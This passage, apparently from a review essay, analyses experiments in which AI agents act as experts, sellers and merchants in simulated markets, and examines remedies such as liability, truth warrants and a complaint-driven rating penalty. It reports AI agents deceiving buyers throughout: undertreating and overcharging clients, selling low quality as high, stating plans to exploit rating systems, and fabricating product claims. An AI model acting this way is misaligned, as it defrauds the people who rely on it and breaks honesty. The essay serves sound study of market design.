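Erlei had earlier run the one-round market with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in both roles, and the results were similar. Without liability, no consumer ever bought, whatever the experts' instructions. Self-interested experts undertreated and overcharged, and experts with no stated objective mostly did the same. This behavior is therefore not unique to GPT-5.1. But both models are older than those in Malenfant's experiments, and some of those newer models gave up part of their own payoff to help a partner. The prompts in both credence-goods experiments also told every agent to "find a strategy to play this game", which may have encouraged even the experts with no stated objective to look for an advantage.

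### Sixteen rounds with AI experts

The researchers then ran 15 markets of 16 rounds for each instruction, with and without reputation. In the reputation condition, each expert kept its label throughout. Without reputation, the labels changed every round, so consumers could not tell who had cheated them. Each agent saw a record of its own past choices and results, as the students had.

The table compares these markets with the students' competitive market without liability or verifiability. It shows realised fraud, meaning fraud against consumers who bought.

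| Experts | Undertreatment, no reputation | Undertreatment, reputation | Overcharging, no reputation | Overcharging, reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| AI, default | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| AI, self-interested | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| AI, fair-minded | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| AI, efficiency-minded | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

A one-sentence instruction had a far larger effect than reputation. Self-interested experts undertreated nearly every consumer with a big problem, while the other two instructed groups almost never did. Fair-minded experts, however, overtreated about a quarter of the consumers with small problems by giving them the major treatment. Overtreatment wastes 4 points, but it can bring the two sides' payoffs closer together, as these experts had been instructed to do.

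Reputation's effect on overcharging by default experts is hard to interpret. In the table, reputation raises the realised rate from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers also measured intended fraud, which includes the decisions of experts nobody chose. By that measure, default experts overcharged slightly less when consumers could recognise them. The two measures can differ because realised fraud depends on which experts consumers choose. But almost all default experts intended to overcharge, so the realised rate could be as low as 0.62 only if consumers chose the few exceptions unusually often. The fall in undertreatment is more reliable because it appears in both measures.

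The instructions may partly explain the self-interested result. In the published prompt, the researchers tell these experts to maximise their payoff "in this 1 round". If they kept that phrase in the repeated markets, they were telling the experts to ignore future business, and reputation had little chance of working. An expert that did look ahead could still have reached the same result by backward induction.

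### Customers who keep coming back

The researchers attribute the persistent fraud mainly to the consumers. In the markets with self-interested experts, initial prices were so high that almost nobody bought. Prices then fell quickly, and from the fourth round nearly every consumer was buying. Consumers had a record of their own losses and, in markets with reputation, could see which experts had caused them, but they kept buying as long as prices were low.

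Prices were too high to make buying from self-interested experts worthwhile. Consumers paid them 3.95 on average without reputation and 4.11 with it. With half the problems unsolved, consumers were left with an average of 1.05 or 0.89, well below the 1.6 they would have received for staying out. The threat of leaving deters cheating only if consumers carry it out, and these consumers mostly stayed in the market.

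The AI experts hardly ever faced a real penalty for undertreatment, so their near-constant undertreatment does not show that they would ignore one. Researchers could test the experts' response directly by scripting consumers to always leave an expert who does not solve their problem, much as Malenfant used a scripted partner to isolate the willingness to help.

In the same competitive market with reputation, the students playing consumers earned 0.94 per round, and they too would have earned more by staying out. People seem to react more strongly to undertreatment than GPT-5.1 does, but the evidence that they punish it comes from Dulleck and colleagues' paired markets. Consumers there could only accept or refuse a single expert, so people and GPT-5.1 did not face the same choice.

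Price competition also concentrated trade. The next table gives averages for the markets with reputation but without verifiability. An expert is active in a round if it has at least one client.

| Experts | Price paid | Clients per active expert | Expert's profit per round | Consumer's profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 5.80 | 1.54 | 2.65 | 0.94 |
| AI, default | 4.63 | 3.10 | 2.17 | 2.87 |
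| AI, self-interested | 4.11 | 2.70 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| AI, fair-minded | 5.32 | 2.90 | 0.93 | 4.42 |
| AI, efficiency-minded | 3.42 | 3.14 | −1.06 | 6.42 |

When the consumers were AI agents, one expert usually got most of the trade in a round. The consumers all ran on the same model, so they probably judged offers similarly. Trade might spread more evenly if the consumers ran on several different models.

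The efficiency-minded experts also show why firms may not keep honest instructions. They charged so little that they lost money on average, which a real firm could not sustain. The low prices fit their instructions, because a low price attracts consumers without reducing the combined payoff of expert and consumer. Under verifiability, both groups of honest experts made a profit, between 0.31 and 1.15 per round, so an owner would have less reason to replace their instructions with selfish ones.

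### Efficiency figures that need adjusting

Efficiency here means the share of the possible gains from trade that a market achieves. In the competitive market without liability or verifiability, the published figures are:

| Experts | No reputation | Reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| AI, default | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| AI, self-interested | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| AI, fair-minded | 0.89 | 0.85 |
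| AI, efficiency-minded | 0.87 | 0.85 |

On these numbers, even markets full of dishonest AI experts were more efficient than the students' markets. Much of that lead comes from a difference in the rules. A student expert without clients received 1.6, while an AI expert without clients received nothing. Efficiency counts only income above what the players could earn without trading, which is 12.8 per round for the students and 6.4 for the AI agents. The students' income without reputation was 14.28, which gives an efficiency of 0.45 when measured from the AI baseline instead of 0.13. This adjustment overstates the students' efficiency, because their income includes some of the payments to experts without clients, but it removes most of the gap.

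The effect of reputation on the self-interested markets is also doubtful. Total income per round was 15.2 without reputation and 9.8 with it. If half of the buyers have small problems and experts leave every big problem unsolved, each sale creates on average 5 − 2 = 3 points, and four sales create 12. An average of 15.2 is possible only if far more than half of the buyers had small problems. The published figures imply a share of about 69% without reputation and 47% with it. Since the experts undertreated at the same rate in both conditions, the different mix of problems accounts for the fall in income.

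The same difficulty affects the finding that verifiability often makes AI markets worse. For default experts without reputation, verifiability appeared to cut income from 14.6 to 8.0 per round. But undertreatment was nearly universal in both cases, and more consumers bought under verifiability. With an even mix of problems, the same behaviour would have produced an income of about 10.7 without verifiability and 11.9 with it. These data are therefore not good evidence that verifiability does harm, though they also don't show that it stops fraud. Self-interested experts undertreated 97% of consumers with big problems under verifiability alone and 100% once reputation was added, compared with 53% and 36% for the students.

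The honest groups' high efficiency is easier to trust because it follows from their solving nearly all the big problems. Still, fifteen markets per condition are few when results depend this much on chance.

The 16-round AI markets left out liability because it had already led to full participation in a single round. Liability worked for students, Claude and GPT-5.1 by removing the option to undertreat, so it does not depend on an expert's motives or a consumer's judgement. It is harder to enforce outside a laboratory. Dulleck and colleagues note that a court may be unable to establish whether a treatment succeeded, and that the result may depend partly on what the consumer did.

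### When clients can see the instructions

If an AI expert's honesty depends largely on its instructions, clients would benefit from knowing those instructions. Erlei tested this with human consumers, after measuring how they treated experts run by Claude under selfish instructions.

Without liability or verifiability, between 44% and 50% of consumers bought from the AI experts, compared with 66% from human experts. Under liability, about 77% bought, whether the experts were AI or human. With neither rule, the AI experts still earned more than the human experts. When Claude had only the instructions and no data from earlier markets, a group of four AI experts earned a total of 5.2 per round, compared with 3.2 for four human experts. Their consumers earned 3.6, compared with 7.4 for consumers in the human markets. A firm could therefore profit from replacing honest staff with a selfish agent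 even if it lost customers.

Erlei then let human experts hand their decisions to Claude and choose its objective. The most popular choices were self-interest and maximising the combined payoff. When consumers could see the choice, experts whose agents maximised the combined payoff took business from both selfish agents and human experts, and the market became more efficient than one with human experts alone. The improvement disappeared when the choice was hidden.

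Consumers in the experiment could rely on what they saw. In an ordinary market, a firm could advertise a generous agent but run a selfish one, and Erlei suggests that some regulation may be needed before consumers can trust such claims. Another possibility is a deposit that the firm loses if its claim proves false.

### A job market with a public record

GPT-5.1's consumers knew only their own history, but in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) simulated a market where each agent has a public record. In each round, an AI agent either bids for jobs or trains to get better at one type of work. After a job, the agent's public score for that type of work rises or falls with the quality delivered, and recent jobs count more.

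The simulated platform chooses between bids by a fixed formula:

score = reputation^0.6 × (bid ÷ budget)^−0.4,

with some random variation added. Halving a bid raises the score by about 32%, and doubling reputation raises it by about 52%. Past quality therefore always affects who gets the next job, whereas GPT-5.1's consumers could disregard it.

Competition on price was strong here too. When the platform revealed the previous round's winning bids, later winning bids averaged 61% of the client's budget, compared with 71% when it kept them secret. Agents also tended to train less when they could see past winning bids, although this effect varied with the design of the reputation system. In a test of eight language models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B took the largest market share, 15%, with winning bids that averaged 55% of the budget.

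Trade could also become concentrated, because one agent can do several jobs at once. Chiu and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents have equal shares and approaches 1 when one agent has everything. In markets of 100 agents that acted at random, the coefficient was 0.70 with one type of job and 0.24 with 64 types. Reputation was separate for each type, so agents could find niches. They can't do this in the credence-goods market, which has only one kind of service.

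The simulation is less informative about cheating, because its agents cannot choose to do a job badly to save money. The quality of their work depends on their skill, which they can improve by training, so the reputation system deals mainly with adverse selection. The result closest to moral hazard is that when Chiu and colleagues tied payment to the quality delivered, average client benefit rose from 0.31 to 0.66 on their scale, and agents generally trained more.

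Chiu and colleagues suggest that perfect, free verification of quality would make reputation unnecessary and leave agents to compete on price alone. In a credence-goods market, the check would have to cover the diagnosis as well as the work. Even if a consumer can prove that the expert gave the minor treatment, the consumer didn't know when the expert chose it whether the problem needed the major one.

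## Sellers who plan around ratings, and a deposit that backs their claims

Proof is much easier to get when goods come in two grades and buyers learn the grade on delivery. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated such a market, TruthMarketTwin, where ten AI sellers trade with ten AI buyers for ten rounds. The sellers offer products instead of services, but each secretly chooses between a costly version and a cheap one, and the buyer pays before learning which.

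In one version of the market, sellers have only ratings to worry about, while in the other they can also back a claim with a *truth warrant*, a deposit they lose if a buyer proves the claim false. Van Alstyne (2020), in *Proposal: A Market for Truth to Address False Ads on Social Media*, suggested such deposits for political advertising. Anyone who disputed an ad could pay a fee to have an independent fact-checker judge it, and the injured party would receive the deposit if the ad proved false. The advertiser would get the deposit back if the ad proved true or nobody challenged it within about 30 days, so an honest guarantee would cost nothing.

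### One round of trading

Each round of TruthMarketTwin has four steps:

1. Each seller decides how many items to make, whether to make them in high or low quality, and which quality to advertise. In the market with warrants, it also decides which claims to back with a deposit.
2. Buyers take turns in random order. They see the advertised quality, the price, the seller's rating and any warrant, and choose what to buy.
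3. Buyers learn the true quality and give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They can also pay 1 to challenge a warranted claim.
4. The ratings join the seller's public record after a delay.

Sellers can also re-enter under a new identity once an early waiting period has passed.

High quality costs the seller 4 to make and is worth 12 to the buyer, while low quality costs 2 and is worth 4. The platform fixes the price at 8 for anything advertised as high quality and 3 for anything advertised as low. The deposit on a high-quality claim is 8, the value a cheated buyer loses.

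| Sale | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, sold as high | 4 | 4 |
| Low quality, sold as low | 1 | 1 |
| Low quality, sold as high | 6 | −4 |
| Low quality, sold as high, with a successful challenge | −2 | 3 |

### How often buyers must challenge

Let p be the probability that a false, warranted claim leads to a successful challenge. The seller's expected profit from cheating is then 6 − 8p, compared with 4 from an honest high-quality sale. Honesty pays better when

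6 − 8p < 4, so p > 1/4.

The 1/4 is the amount the seller saves by cheating (2) divided by the deposit (8), so a larger deposit would work with fewer challenges.

Cheated buyers have good reason to challenge. A buyer who pays 8 for an item worth 4 loses 4. The buyer can then pay another 1 to challenge, receive the deposit of 8, and end up 3 ahead. If every cheated buyer does this, p is close to 1 and cheating under a warrant loses money.

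The 25% threshold comes from comparing profits on a single item, but a seller has 18 to spend on production each round. That pays for four high-quality items, which bring a profit of 16, or nine low-quality ones, which bring 54 if the seller passes them all off as high quality. With warrants on all nine, a cheating seller's expected profit is 54 − 72p, which falls below 16 only when p is above about 53%. This assumes that deposits don't come out of the production budget. Buyers who always challenge would meet this stricter condition too.

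A deposit also avoids two weaknesses of ratings. The seller loses the money in the same round, so the threat works even when the seller knows the round is the last. Re-entering under a new identity doesn't help the seller, because it doesn't bring the deposit back.

However, the warrant is optional, and a seller who cheats without one keeps the full 6. The deposit therefore protects buyers only if they refuse high-quality claims that have no warrant. Lei and colleagues show that this can be a stable outcome. Honest sellers always attach a warrant because it costs them nothing, so buyers can take a missing warrant as a sign of a lie. If warrants did not exist, equally careful buyers would buy only goods advertised as low quality.

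The AI buyers were less careful. They had plenty of money, and in every condition they bought everything the sellers listed. Lei and colleagues had told the sellers that a higher rating might attract more buyers, but because the buyers bought everything, a bad rating never lost a seller a sale. In the market with ratings alone, a seller that understood this would have cheated on every item in every round.

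### What the sellers planned

In every round of the ratings-only market, Lei and colleagues asked each seller about the five exploits Kerr and Cohen described. They kept these interviews out of the sellers' memory so the questions would not influence later decisions. The table gives the share of answers in which the seller chose the exploit.

| Exploit | What the seller agreed to do | Share |
|---|---|---|
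| Exit | Sell low quality if this were the final round | 100% |
| Re-entry | Take a new identity to clear many bad reviews | 63.4% |
| Initial window | Sell low quality while buyers have no record to consult | 43.4% |
| Value imbalance | Cut prices to build a high reputation quickly | 23.2% |
| Reputation lag | Act dishonestly before the ratings appear | 16.2% |

These are stated intentions, and the wording of the questions probably influenced them. Every question described an exploit and offered it as option A, with a more honest or patient course as option B. In the re-entry question, the researchers told all sellers, including the honest ones, that they had collected many bad reviews through fraud. The value-imbalance question was about cutting prices, which sellers could not do in this market and which is not dishonest in itself. The least popular option was the only one that contained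 the word "dishonestly". Lei and colleagues interpret the figures as rational targeting, in which sellers prefer exploits that are unlikely to be detected, but the differences in wording could produce much the same ranking.

A model's reports about itself are also, in general, a poor guide to its behaviour. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models a questionnaire about their habits and had people rate samples of the models' writing. The average correlation between the questionnaire answers and the ratings was 0.09. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), researchers altered models' internal states using descriptions of cautious or risk-taking characters. This changed the models' reported attitudes to risk but almost never changed their choices. Both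 findings concern broad traits, and a model's answer about a specific plan in a specific market may predict its behaviour better.

### What the sellers did

In an average run of the ratings-only market, the sellers listed 131.6 low-quality items as high quality, or 26.2% of all listings, and re-entered the market 10.6 times. When Lei and colleagues compare this market with the one that has warrants, they give a lower figure of 45.8 false listings out of 357.0, or 12.8%, and don't explain the difference. By either figure, most listings were honest, even though the sellers' only stated goal was profit and cheating paid more.

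Sellers mostly did not carry out the plan to cheat in the last round. In the runs used for the comparison, they made an average of at least 13 high-quality items in every round, so they did not all switch to low quality in round 10. The number of low-quality items was highest in round 1, at 48.2, about a third of all the low-quality items in the whole run, and stayed between 10 and 13 from the second round on. This looks more like use of the initial window, although some of the round 1 items were honestly advertised. Lei and colleagues did find that sellers' written reasoning turned to deception more often in rounds 8 to 10.

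The sellers may have shown restraint because they believed what the researchers had told them about ratings. The re-entries are consistent with this, because sellers could take only one action per round, so a seller that re-entered apparently gave up a round of sales to clear a record that had not lost it any customers. Training in honesty, or a failure to work out the most profitable strategy, could also explain the restraint, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

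### Less cheating with warrants

Cheating fell sharply when sellers could offer warrants. The table gives averages per run.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Items sold | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| High quality, sold as high | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Low quality, sold as low | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Low quality, sold as high | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' total utility (value received minus price) | 776 | 1,485 |

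The share of false sales fell from 12.8% to 3.0%. Buyers gained most, with their average benefit per item rising from 2.17 to 3.22. Sellers' profit per item hardly changed, going from 3.46 to 3.52, so their higher total profit came almost entirely from selling more items.

Trade grew with warrants because sellers produced more. By the published figures, they spent about 64% of their production budgets without warrants and 92% with them. Lei and colleagues suggest that trade grew because buyers took warrants as a sign of credibility, but this can't be the direct cause, since buyers bought everything on offer in both markets. It isn't clear why production rose. Without warrants, some sellers may have produced less because they expected buyers to distrust them, and time lost to re-entry may also have contributed.

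The totals also imply that no seller ever lost a deposit. If each of the 14.0 false sales earned the full 6, the sellers' profit would be

364.6 × 4 + 83.0 × 1 + 14.0 × 6 = 1,625.4,

which is exactly the published figure. The buyers' total likewise leaves no room for money won in challenges. Unless the researchers left penalties out of both totals, either sellers cheated only on items without a warrant, or buyers did not challenge the false claims.

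The improvement therefore came from sellers who changed their behaviour in advance. A good deterrent should work this way, but sellers could have avoided this one by skipping the warrant and cheated without risking a deposit. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that ran all the agents, mostly didn't do this. Lei and colleagues found that sellers in the ratings-only market reasoned mainly about repairing their reputations, while sellers with warrants reasoned about quality and truthful marketing. They conclude that enforcement changes how agents think. But their instructions for the market with warrants also explained at length what a false claim could cost, and that text alone may have turned the sellers' attention to honesty. Repeating the experiment with the same text but buyers who never challenge a claim would help show whether the threat has to be enforced to work.

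### Sellers under financial pressure

Lei and colleagues then posted bad news in a channel where sellers could talk to each other. The three messages were about higher platform fees, price cuts of 18% to 25% by competitors, and a loan payment that the seller could not afford.

| Pressure | False sales, ratings only | False sales, with warrants | Buyers' utility, ratings only | Buyers' utility, with warrants |
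|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 14.0 | 776 | 1,485 |
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 | 1,432 | 1,584 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 | 1,351 | 1,450 |
| Loan payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 | 1,447 | 1,565 |

Warrants nearly eliminated cheating under two of the pressures but made little difference in the price war, where the two averages differed by 1.8, less than either standard deviation (6.6 and 7.8). Lei and colleagues attribute this to a price war squeezing profit margins and making honesty less attractive. But the platform fixed prices in this market, so the price-war message didn't change the real margins. If the message weakened the warrants, it did so by changing what the sellers believed or cared about.

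More surprisingly, without warrants, sellers under pressure cheated far less than sellers in the calm market. Only the pressured sellers could talk to each other, and no test allowed conversation without bad news, so either change might have reduced the cheating. With so few false sales remaining, warrants had less to prevent, and the price war with warrants still produced fewer false sales than the calm market with warrants.

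### Human buyers

Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, ran an earlier experiment with 250 human participants and about 5,000 rounds of sales. According to the summary on Boston University's *research papers* page, people bought products from advertisements written by language models, and misleading advertising and harm to buyers increased. Warrants curbed the deception and raised honest sellers' profits. Lei and colleagues treat their results as a replication with AI on both sides of the market.

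A related working paper, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), describes such a market in more detail. It also has 250 human participants and 5,208 rounds, so the two papers may share data. Its seven sellers were scripted programs, including one that always cheated and one that was honest until the last round. The experiment is good evidence about how people respond to warrants, but it can't show whether an AI seller would choose to cheat.

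People in this experiment avoided products without a warrant, which GPT-4o's buyers failed to do. For sellers with similar ratings, the researchers' regression estimates average sales of about 0.37 per product per round in the market without warrants. In the market with warrants, the average was about 0.49 for products with one and 0.19 for products without. The scripts may have made it easy to learn to avoid products without a warrant. In the slides for an earlier pilot, *Improving the Governance of Digital Platforms with Interactive Marketplace Experiments*, every script that delivered high quality in a given round also attached a warrant, so a missing warrant always meant low quality.

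The human buyers' total utility was lower with warrants than without them. A warranted product cost 12 instead of 10, and buyers had no extra money to spend, so sales fell by 11.4%. Some buyers also challenged true claims, apparently hoping to win the deposit, and lost the fee. In TruthMarketTwin a warrant added nothing to the price, so the near doubling of buyers' utility there looks like a best case.

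A warrant may also make a false claim more credible, at least until someone challenges the claim, according to a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI).

### An old model that knew the rules

Lei and colleagues ran each condition only five times, and they used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Newer models could behave quite differently. In the market for expert services, GPT-5.1 undertreated almost every client it could when told to maximise its own payoff, while GPT-4o passed up most of a similar profit. A seller with GPT-5.1's approach might soon notice that it could cheat without a warrant.

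In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied a market where AI agents choose software tools. They told seller agents only to get their tools selected more often. Under all five models tested, sellers rewrote their descriptions to promise a growing range of data, including kinds that their tools returned for fewer than half of the requests. The number of claims that contradicted the sellers' own evidence differed about tenfold between models, so a result from GPT-4o alone is weak evidence of how much cheating to expect from other models.

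The sellers in *Toolflation* found this way of misleading buyers by themselves. In TruthMarketTwin, Lei and colleagues told sellers that they could advertise any quality regardless of what they made and how much they would earn by passing off low quality as high. They also gave sellers a ready-made command for re-entry. The sellers were not instructed to cheat, but they didn't need to discover that cheating was possible or what it would earn. They also knew the exact penalty under the warrants before they had seen anyone pay it.

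### Services whose quality is hard to prove

Every challenge in TruthMarketTwin costs 1 and reaches the right verdict. Suppose instead that only one false claim in ten leads to a lost deposit, because clients rarely notice or can't prove their case. The deposit would then have to be above 20, two and a half times the price of the item, to remove the gain of 2 from cheating. Small firms might not be able to afford that, and a large deposit gives dishonest clients more reason to complain.

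Wrong verdicts against honest sellers do further damage. If an honest seller loses the deposit with probability f, its expected profit is 4 − 8f, and the condition for honesty becomes

p − f > 1/4.

If cheats lose the deposit 60% of the time and honest sellers lose it 40% of the time, the difference is only 20 percentage points, and cheating pays better even though cheats usually lose it.

Reliable verdicts are hard to reach for credence goods such as legal advice, medical treatment and investment advice. The buyer of a market report can check its facts but will find it harder to prove that the provider overlooked something important. Clients may need another expert to judge such work, which costs far more than the token fee in the simulation. The pilot's slides list imperfect judgement among the open problems.

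Van Alstyne proposed returning half of the deposit when an advertisement is half true. This could help with work of middling quality, but someone would still have to decide how good the work was. A provider could instead use a deposit to back a narrower claim that is easier to check, such as that it read every document in a file or ran a particular AI model. A platform might then audit a random sample of jobs and take the deposit when it finds a false claim, so enforcement would not depend on clients noticing the problem.

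## A rating penalty built only from customer complaints

A truth warrant is useful only if someone can prove a claim false. Most marketplaces have only complaints from some buyers, and some of those complaints are mistaken. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty (CARP), a rating penalty for platforms that never learn whether a merchant's claims are true. The paper pairs CARP with Self-Penalty-Aware Reflective Correction (SPARC), a short note added to an AI merchant's instructions after its rating falls.

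The hidden choice here is what to claim about a product, not how much work to do. A provider that overstates its service makes the same kind of choice.

### Merchants told to be honest

Yang and colleagues built a simulated marketplace from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. They published some of each product's true attributes, withheld the rest, and let AI merchants add claims to the listing. A claim counts as fabricated if the full catalogue record doesn't support it. The merchants had instructions to include only genuine attributes, but under pressure to beat competitors they fabricated claims at rates of 63% to 80%, depending on the model.

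Rewording the instruction helped little. Across six versions, including a strict order, an ethical appeal and a checklist, rates ranged from 43% to 93% under one kind of competitive pressure and from 52% to 83% under another. Only a warning about complaints and a penalty made a large difference, and only for GPT-4.1-mini, with a rate of 48%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a rate of 43%. The rates for Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 stayed at 81% and 72%.

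These merchants had conflicting instructions, though. One prompt made beating competitors on attractiveness the only objective. The other ended with "Ignore generic disclaimers", which a model could reasonably apply to the request for honesty. The rates therefore partly measure which instruction a model follows. Real owners may well write prompts like these, but all four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may handle the conflict differently. Fabrication was also negligible when a merchant's product had no close rivals.

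False claims did attract customers. When AI buyers chose between an honest listing and the same listing with one invented feature, they chose the false one at least 80% of the time. This was a sensible choice, since they couldn't check the claims. Training a model to win sales can make it more likely to make false claims. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) gives an example in which a model trained this way advertised a case as silicone, a detail it had made up.

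### How complaints become a rating

Each merchant has a reputation r between 0 and 1, which it sees as a rating of up to five stars. Let f be the share of its added claims that are false. The harm it does in a round is H = b(r) × f, where b(r) is its reach, which grows with its reputation. The platform sees neither f nor H. It sees only the complaint rate:

D = q(r) × H + e × (1 − H) + noise,

where q(r) is the chance that a misled buyer complains and e is the chance that a satisfied buyer complains by mistake. The reputation then changes to

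new r = r + ρ(1 − r) − P,

where ρ is the speed at which a reputation recovers and P is the penalty. The result always stays between 0 and 1, and a merchant with a lower reputation sells less.

The simplest penalty is flat, P = c × D, where c sets its strength. This harms honest merchants because they also receive mistaken complaints. An honest merchant's reputation settles where recovery and penalty cancel out, at r = 1 − c × e/ρ. If 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake (e = 0.05), ρ is 0.25 and c is 1, the honest merchant settles at 0.8, or four stars. If the platform triples c to deter liars, the honest merchant falls to two stars.

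A flat penalty is also too weak against trusted merchants. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise a highly rated merchant less, so q(r) falls as r rises. The same lie therefore leads to fewer complaints and a smaller penalty when the merchant's rating is high, which is also when the merchant reaches the most buyers.

CARP changes the formula to

P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

To protect honest merchants, the platform ignores complaints up to a rate τ, the tolerance band, which it sets a little above e. The slope λ makes the penalty harsher for merchants with better reputations, to make up for misled buyers complaining about them less often. Yang and colleagues set λ = q(0)/q(1) − 1. Their value of 3.6 means a misled buyer is 4.6 times as likely to complain about a merchant with no stars as about one with five.

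Take two merchants with a reputation of 0.9, or 4.5 stars, and let τ = 0.075 and λ = 3.6.

| | Honest merchant | Dishonest merchant |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint rate D | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Complaints above τ | 0 | 0.125 |
| Severity, 1 + λr | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| CARP penalty | 0 | 0.53c |
| Flat penalty | 0.05c | 0.20c |

With c = 1 and ρ = 0.25, the honest merchant's rating rises slightly to 0.925, while the dishonest merchant's falls to 0.395, or about two stars. The flat penalty would have lowered the honest merchant's rating a quarter as much as it lowered the dishonest merchant's.

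### Lies that fit inside the tolerance band

A merchant that tells only a few lies can keep its complaint rate below τ and pay nothing. At full reach and without noise, it can do this as long as

f ≤ (τ − e)/(q(r) − e).

Yang and colleagues calculate that such a merchant would do little damage. In their standard setting, the harm to consumers is 0.023 on a scale where 1 means every buyer is misled. It rises to 0.088 if only 30% of misled buyers complain, and to 0.125 if mistaken complaints become four times as common.

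But their formula uses a single value of q, so it leaves out the decline in q for trusted merchants, which was the reason for the slope. If λ is 3.6, q(1) can't be above 1/4.6, or about 0.22, even if every buyer misled by a merchant with no stars complains. With e = 0.05, a five-star merchant can then invent 15% of its added claims without penalty. If only half of the buyers misled by a merchant with no stars complain, the five-star merchant can invent 43%. If fewer than about 35% of them complain, it can invent all of its added claims, because its complaint rate never reaches the band. A larger λ doesn't help, because it multiplies a penalty of zero.

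### Protection for honest merchants

Yang and colleagues compared CARP with five other rules and with no penalty at all, in markets of 30 merchants over five rounds. They ran 30 versions of the market for each of the four models. Honest merchants kept 100% of their sales under CARP, 91% under a flat penalty with c = 3, and 89% under CARP without its tolerance band. These merchants kept 96% under each of three established methods, including the Beta Reputation System that Kerr and Cohen tested.

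The 100% follows largely from the design, because τ lies above the rate of mistaken complaints. Small merchants could do worse in practice. A merchant with 20 sales per round, each with a 5% chance of a mistaken complaint, has a 26% chance of receiving two or more, which puts its complaint rate at 10% or higher, above the band. A merchant with 1,000 sales would almost never reach that rate by chance. The slope also makes the penalty for bad luck harshest for merchants with the best ratings, which gives rivals a reason to file false complaints against them.

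The total welfare comparison adds the share of buyers who were misled in their choice to the share of sales that honest merchants lost. CARP had the best result with all four models. Yang and colleagues report that CARP and SPARC together closed most of the gap to a platform that knows the truth, but they show this on a logarithmic chart and give no figure for the remaining gap. Every merchant in the comparison also had SPARC installed, so the ranking may not hold for merchants without it.

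### A note after the rating falls

CARP can protect buyers even if merchants keep lying, because merchants with low ratings sell less. Whether it also makes them more honest is a separate question, and Yang and colleagues tested it with four groups of merchants over six rounds:

| Group | Can false claims lower the rating? | Added text |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | None |
| B | No | Neutral note |
| C | Yes | Neutral note |
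| D | Yes | SPARC note |

In groups A and B, merchants faced no penalty for lying because their ratings stayed high. The neutral note was a request for merchants to review how they organised and worded their listings. It was the same length as the SPARC note and appeared in the same rounds, so the comparison controls for any effect of simply asking a model to reflect.

The neutral note barely changed the fabrication rate, which moved by −0.02 to +0.04 from group A to group B, depending on the model. The penalty without SPARC also had almost no effect (group B compared with group C). With a version of SPARC that stays in the merchant's memory, fabrication was much lower in group D than in group B. It fell by 0.57 ± 0.03 and 0.62 ± 0.04 for the two open-weight models, Gemma and Llama, and by 0.17 ± 0.04 and 0.34 ± 0.04 for the two closed models (95% confidence intervals). Gemma's rate settled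 at 0.16 and Llama's at 0.20. Without memory, merchants stopped lying while their rating was falling and started again once it recovered.

The result for group C matters most for rating systems in general. These merchants saw their stars and sales in every round, were told to maximise long-run sales, and knew that sales depended on reputation. They kept lying even though the penalty reduced their sales, and they apparently didn't connect the loss with their false claims. Losses also had no clear effect in another simulated market. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports an odds ratio of 0.85 for misleading messages from agents whose revenue was falling, with a 95% interval from 0.28 to 2.45. That interval is consistent with a large effect in either direction.

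### Self-interest or obedience

Yang and colleagues call the honesty in group D self-interested. The merchants lied when lying had no penalty and stopped when it reduced their sales, and the SPARC note never mentions honesty. But besides telling the merchant that its last change is hurting it, the note instructs it to "Reverse that specific change this round." The version with memory also forbids making the change again. A merchant that simply obeyed would remove its latest claims and look honest, whether or not it cared about sales.

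The four groups can't separate these explanations, because no merchant received the SPARC note while lying carried no penalty. A fifth group, whose ratings hadn't fallen, could receive the note at the same times as group D. If those merchants also removed their claims, obedience would explain much of the effect. Another useful test would be to give the note to an honest merchant after a run of mistaken complaints. If the merchant deleted a true claim, the note would be making listings shorter rather than more honest.

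The merchants' written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. An AI classifier found that 62% to 80% of the explanations under SPARC attributed a fall in rating or sales to the merchant's own claim, which almost repeats the content of the note. In another test, the prompt explained in every round that false claims lead to complaints and lost sales. Merchants often gave the same kind of explanation, but their fabrication rate stayed near 0.5, compared with 0.06 to 0.31 under SPARC. Yang and colleagues conclude that only an experienced cost changes behaviour. However, Group C also experienced the cost and didn't change. Behaviour changed when a loss came with an instruction about what to do next.

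In practice, the merchant's owner decides whether to install that instruction. The platform controls ratings but not the software that its merchants use. It could send the note with each new rating, but the owner could filter it out. An owner has reason to install SPARC if lying loses more sales than it wins, which might be the case under a strong penalty. An owner could also install software that keeps lies just inside the tolerance band.

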